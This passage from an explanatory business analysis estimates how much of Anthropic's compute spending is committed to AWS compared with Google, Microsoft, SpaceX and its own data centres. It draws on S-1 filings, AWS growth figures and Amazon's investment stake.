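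There is good evidence for the shortage. Jassy said on the October call that AWS was selling capacity as fast as it could add it, even after adding 3.8 GW in twelve months, and that power was probably the industry's bottleneck. Anthropic then grew much faster than its targets. Its run-rate revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) passed $30 billion by April 2026, and Anthropic admitted that consumer growth had hurt reliability at peak hours. A company that short of computing capacity buys from every supplier that can deliver, and Anthropic could not spare the capacity it already had at AWS.

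However, a shortage does not rule out a shift. If Anthropic doubled its use of AWS and tripled its use of Google, AWS would gain a lot of business but still lose share.

### What AWS's growth settled

AWS's results are strong evidence against the idea that the Google deal would damage it. AWS grew 20.2% in the third quarter of 2025, above the 18% analysts had expected (Bloomberg, *Amazon’s Cloud Acceleration Calms Investor Fears of AI Bubble*, 2025). Growth reached 37% in the second quarter of 2026 and 39.3% in the third, when revenue was $46 billion (D'Innocenzio, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, 2026). Growth had then accelerated for six quarters in a row, according to a Chinese-language account of Amazon's results call (鲍, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, 2026). AWS's backlog was $578 billion, up from $200 billion a year earlier. Jassy now expects AWS to grow by more than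 40% in both 2027 and 2028 (Bishop, *AWS growth hits 39%, its fastest in nearly five years*, 2026).

Ontiveros and colleagues were right that AWS's growth would pass 20%, which happened a quarter before their deadline. It is less certain that Anthropic was the reason. They had written in September that the new campuses were earning little, and Olsavsky credited AI services, ordinary cloud services and new capacity. Amazon's figures allow a rough check. If "multibillion-dollar" means at least $2 billion a year, growth of 150% in a quarter implies that Trainium2 brought in at least $300 million more than in the quarter before. That is about one percentage point of AWS's growth, which accelerated by 2.7 points in total. Since Anthropic was the chip's biggest outside customer, it probably explains a substantial part of the acceleration but not most of it.

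In the spring of 2026, Bank of America made a similar estimate, according to Finviz's *Anthropic's AI Boom Could Mean Big Money For Amazon's AWS*. If AWS received half of the $12 billion that Anthropic expected to spend on training that year, its first-quarter revenue could rise by up to $1 billion from the previous quarter. The bank's existing forecast was an increase of $900 million for all of AWS. The half share was an assumption, which shows how little outsiders knew about where Anthropic trained its models.

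By then, much of what Amazon earned from Anthropic came from Claude sales through Bedrock. In *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag*, Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) estimated in May that Bedrock would add nine percentage points to AWS's growth in the second quarter, and that 80–90% or more of Bedrock's customers used Anthropic's models. When an AWS customer uses Claude through Bedrock, Anthropic is the seller and books the full price as revenue. AWS collects a fee for the infrastructure and a share of the revenue. This arrangement is riskier for AWS than renting out servers on a long contract, because nobody guarantees the sales, but it is also more profitable.

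Nine points is a bold estimate. It would require at least $2.8 billion of Bedrock revenue in the quarter, about twice the pace Ontiveros and colleagues estimated when they wrote. But Bedrock's revenue had grown 170% in the previous quarter, and AWS grew 37% in the second quarter, so the estimate is not absurd. If it is even roughly right, Barclays's forecast of four points was too low and focused on the wrong source of growth. The forecast depended on Anthropic's training staying at AWS, but much of the growth came from AWS's own customers paying to use Claude.

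None of this refutes Keirstead, because Google Cloud was growing even faster, by 63% in the first quarter of 2026. The Information, as cited by The Decoder, credited this largely to Anthropic's services running there. AWS prospered in the year after the Google deal, but Google may still have gained a larger share of Anthropic's computing.

Curtis's doubts about Trainium have held up less well. On 4 December 2026, Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) wrote in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* that Amazon had "finally proven itself", because Trainium3 gave better performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 in SemiAnalysis's inference tests. Those tests used a newer chip than the one Curtis criticised and did not measure training. Still, demand is strong enough that Amazon plans to sell Trainium to customers outside AWS by the end of 2027. A developer could then use Amazon's chips without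 renting its cloud, so the two parts of Anthropic's label would no longer have to go together.

### AWS and OpenAI

AWS was also reducing its dependence on one partner. In November 2025, it signed a contract to supply computing capacity to OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. SemiAnalysis estimated that all of OpenAI's cloud spending had still gone through Microsoft in the second quarter of that year. Ontiveros and colleagues reported that by May 2026, AWS was selling OpenAI's models through Bedrock on terms similar to Anthropic's, and OpenAI had agreed to a large deal for Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor.

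Jassy has defended this approach in much the same terms he uses for chips. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that, on the October 2026 results call, he predicted that six to eight AI models would be able to handle at least 95% of workloads within two or three years, and that most customers would use several of them. For now, the business is far more concentrated. The Decoder reported in the spring that Anthropic and OpenAI together accounted for roughly half of the $2 trillion backlog at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle.

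## How much of Anthropic's compute spending is promised to AWS?

Anthropic has promised AWS at least $110 billion over the ten years to April 2036. That is about 40% of the minimum it has promised the three largest cloud providers, and about 12% of everything it has committed to spend on compute and infrastructure. Its minimum commitment to Google is larger and covers a shorter period.

### The 2026 contracts

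In April 2026, Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS technologies over ten years and secured up to 5 GW of new capacity for training and running Claude. The agreement covers Graviton processors and Trainium2 through Trainium4 chips, with an option to buy later generations. Anthropic expected nearly 1 GW of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity to come online by the end of 2026. It planned to use some of the extra capacity for Claude on Bedrock and to run more inference in Asia and Europe. Amazon immediately invested $5 billion in Anthropic and offered up to $20 billion more.

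Anthropic would probably have to spend far more than its contract minimum to use the full 5 GW of capacity. The minimum of $110 billion, spread evenly, comes to $11 billion a year. At Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt of Nvidia servers, that would pay for about 1.3 GW. Amazon's Trainium chips are cheaper, so the same annual spending should pay for more capacity, but it is very unlikely to cover 5 GW.

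Earlier in April, Anthropic had signed its agreement with Google and Broadcom for the next generation of TPUs. The companies gave no price. In a later funding statement published by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, Anthropic put the capacity at 5 GW, the same as the Amazon deal's maximum. The Information reported, according to The Decoder, that Anthropic had committed $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years, starting in 2027.

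Anthropic also began renting Nvidia-based capacity from SpaceX, the owner of Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice. By October, further contracts had raised the possible total to $120.5 billion. According to Zinner, the payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026.

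At that rate, Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year, more than its average yearly minimums for Amazon, Google and Microsoft combined. But the periods in which neither side can cancel end in January and March 2027, so Anthropic could leave all of these agreements by the end of June. For a few months, SpaceX may receive more money from Anthropic than any cloud company does.

### What a minimum commitment requires

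Anthropic's contracts with the three clouds are much harder to leave because each sets a minimum commitment that Anthropic must pay over the life of the contract, whether or not it uses the capacity. The S-1 of 26 October 2026 gave the minimums as about $114.5 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. A week later, Anthropic filed an amendment that raised Google's figure to $121.3 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Sean describes the Google contract as a hosting deal that the companies signed in March and amended through October. The final prospectus for the share sale kept these latest minimums for Google and Amazon (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*).

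If Anthropic buys less than it committed to under its Google and Amazon contracts, it must pay the difference, with some adjustments and exceptions. For example, if it had bought only $90 billion of services from Amazon by April 2036, it would owe roughly another $20 billion. It can cancel either contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. The Microsoft contract has the same rule, but Anthropic can also cancel individual blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

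In April, Anthropic announced that it would spend "more than $100 billion" with Amazon, but didn't explain what would happen if it spent less. The S-1 describes a firmer commitment, with a minimum spend and a payment due if Anthropic falls short. The only public figure for capacity is still "up to" 5 GW.

Even under a firm contract, Amazon gets paid only if it builds the capacity and Anthropic has the money. In the amended filing, Anthropic expected to pay $69.8 billion of its commitments in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September. In November, it raised about $91.6 billion from the public offering and $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares, before fees, according to Anthropic (2026). These sums total about $250 billion, or nine-tenths of the three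 clouds' minimums, so Anthropic looks able to pay Amazon for several years.

Paying for the later years of the commitments depends on revenue that Anthropic has not yet earned. Kahn reported that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Amodei handles this uncertainty by planning capacity around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of what the company thinks possible. This approach is cautious, but it relies on Anthropic's own forecast of how slow growth could be.

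### Amazon's share

The table is based only on the amended filing of 2 November. The $895.4 billion total covers purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of them for compute and infrastructure. The yearly averages assume that Anthropic spreads each minimum evenly over the contract.

| Cloud company | Minimum | Period | Average per year | Share of three-cloud total | Share of $895.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
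| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | 44% | 14% |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | 40% | 12% |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | 16% | 5% |
| All three | $276.2 billion | | $34.2 billion | 100% | 31% |

Amazon and Google look close in total, but Google's average is 50% higher, because Anthropic has nearly three fewer years in which to spend the money. On the yearly figures, Amazon's share of the three-cloud total drops to 32%, and Google's rises to 48%. (Zinner ends the Microsoft contract in May 2033, a month earlier than Sean does, which makes almost no difference to its average.)

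Amazon's 12% share of all commitments depends more on what the total includes. AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) reported that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is for arrangements that can still be terminated or that depend on conditions. Without them, Amazon's share would be about 16%. A further amendment on 10 November raised the full total to $900.9 billion, which leaves Amazon's share of it at 12%.

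Newspapers published several other totals after the first filing, and most of the differences come from what each one counts:

- Kahn's $389.9 billion adds the three original cloud minimums to the $120.5 billion maximum for SpaceX, so it combines sums that Anthropic must pay with one that it can avoid. Amazon's share of it is 28%.
- Kahn's $475 billion also includes smaller cloud suppliers such as Nscale and Lambda, and his figure of up to $750 billion adds leases of chips. Amazon has 23% of the first total and about 15% of the second.
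- Forlini reached $542–567 billion by adding $417 billion of agreements with various suppliers to the estimated cost of TPU capacity for later years. Amazon's minimum equals about a fifth of that.

The later TPU capacity matters most for comparing Amazon with Google. Anthropic has committed to buy it for delivery between 2028 and 2031, and estimates that it will pay $125–150 billion. It left this estimate out of its table of obligations because the final sum depends on prices, how much capacity arrives and conditions for deploying it. Google is one of several suppliers, but if it received all the money, Amazon's share of the three-cloud total would fall from 40% to about 26%. Amazon's true share is probably between the two.

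The same estimate may help explain the $200 billion that The Information reported for Google. The minimum alone is too small to account for that sum, but the minimum plus part of the later capacity could. Zinner points out that the S-1 does not establish whether the two figures cover the same agreements.

### Why the commitments do not measure use

Anthropic does not appear to have disclosed how its computing is split among suppliers or types of chip. It also redacted the most useful details in the contracts it filed. According to Rijo, these include the price of each group of chips and the units of capacity that Anthropic must reach to receive more money from Amazon.

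The commitments are a poor guide to current spending, partly because they cover future spending. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion. About $5.0 billion of its compute that quarter was bought under short-term commitments, which Anthropic said cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. If Anthropic classes the first SpaceX contract as short-term, that contract would account for $3.75 billion of the $5.0 billion at the full monthly fee.

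This leaves about $4.9 billion for all multi-year suppliers combined, but the average minimums for Google and Amazon alone total $6.9 billion a quarter. The comparison is rough because accounting rules can record a cost at a different time from its payment. Still, Anthropic was probably spending well below the average on at least one of the two contracts, and it will have to spend above the average later. These figures also imply that Amazon received at most about half of Anthropic's compute spending that quarter, unless AWS also supplied some of the short-term capacity.

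Anthropic may also spend far more than the minimum under one contract and barely reach it under another. The Amazon contract offers up to 5 GW, and its minimum would pay for perhaps a third of that, so Anthropic could spend well above it. Prices also differ. If Trainium capacity costs less than the same amount of computing on Nvidia's GPUs, a dollar promised to Amazon buys more computing than a dollar promised to Microsoft, and Amazon's share of the computing would be larger than its share of the money.

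Google's figure in the table understates how much Anthropic relies on Google's chips, because Anthropic can use TPUs without renting them from Google Cloud. The equipment that Anthropic leases from Broadcom presumably consists of TPUs. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes another arrangement, in which a financing vehicle bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The vehicle has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. There has been no comparable way to get Trainium chips outside AWS, so Amazon's figure is a better guide to spending on Amazon's hardware.

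### Amazon as investor and reseller

Amazon is also an investor in Anthropic, which a table of spending doesn't show. It had invested $18 billion by June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). That total includes the first $8 billion and the $5 billion from April. The remaining $5 billion probably came out of the "up to $20 billion" that Amazon had offered, which would explain why the S-1 lists only $15 billion of further financing.

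Amazon's agreement with Anthropic caps Amazon's stake at 12%, although Amazon can waive the limit. But Lichtenberg reported that Amazon held 14.6% when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The two figures may use different share counts. A valuation of $1.5 trillion at $83 a share implies about 18 billion shares, presumably including some that employees can still claim. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares would be about 11% of that total.

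Amazon still holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic because converting them into shares would put it over the cap. If it converted all its notes, it would own 23.6% of the company. When the loans fall due, Amazon can choose to take repayment by reducing what it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements. This makes it even harder to separate Amazon's role as an investor from AWS's role as a supplier.

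Seven of Anthropic's suppliers and partners, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, bought the $26.0 billion of shares in the private sale. Amazon did not take part, and the cap may be one reason. Google bought about $10 billion, bringing its total investment to about $33 billion, nearly twice Amazon's. Amazon still has the larger stake because it bought much of it earlier, at lower prices. Neither company's stake carries a vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting stock as "primarily strategic business partners".

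Amazon also sells Claude to its own customers. Sales through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. The share for the first nine months of 2026 was 44%, which implies a drop to about 40% in the third quarter. Anthropic's direct sales were evidently growing faster by then. The cloud providers' fees rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of the year, according to a Bloomberg report that Lichtenberg cites.

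These percentages do not show how much AWS sold. SemiAnalysis's estimates suggest that Bedrock's share was large, and more than 100,000 customers were running Claude there by April. Even if AWS became a less important supplier of compute, Anthropic would still have a strong reason to stay on good terms with it.

Anthropic warned investors that the three clouds "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". They can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms on the platforms they run, and could use what they learn to improve their own models. They could also give scarce capacity to other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Anthropic admitted that these conflicts would be hard to foresee or reduce. Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's inquiry into such partnerships when she led the agency, told Axios that the investments create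 "the deep kind of conflicts" that worried regulators.

### Anthropic's own data centres

Anthropic's main response is a programme called Anthropic Direct. Forlini reported that outside partners will find the land and power for new data centres and manage the buildings, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity from them. Anthropic began signing these agreements around the end of September 2026. It expects Direct to take a growing share of its compute investment and to be cheaper in the long run.

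Forlini put the programme's rent at $125.2 billion over a five-year lease, before interest, or about $25 billion a year. That is more than twice the average annual minimum for Amazon. Anthropic will still depend on other companies for land, power and chips, but fewer of them will also compete with it to sell AI models.

Anthropic would be an obvious buyer once Amazon starts selling Trainium chips outside AWS. Buying them directly could reduce AWS's share of Anthropic's computing without ending Anthropic's use of Trainium.
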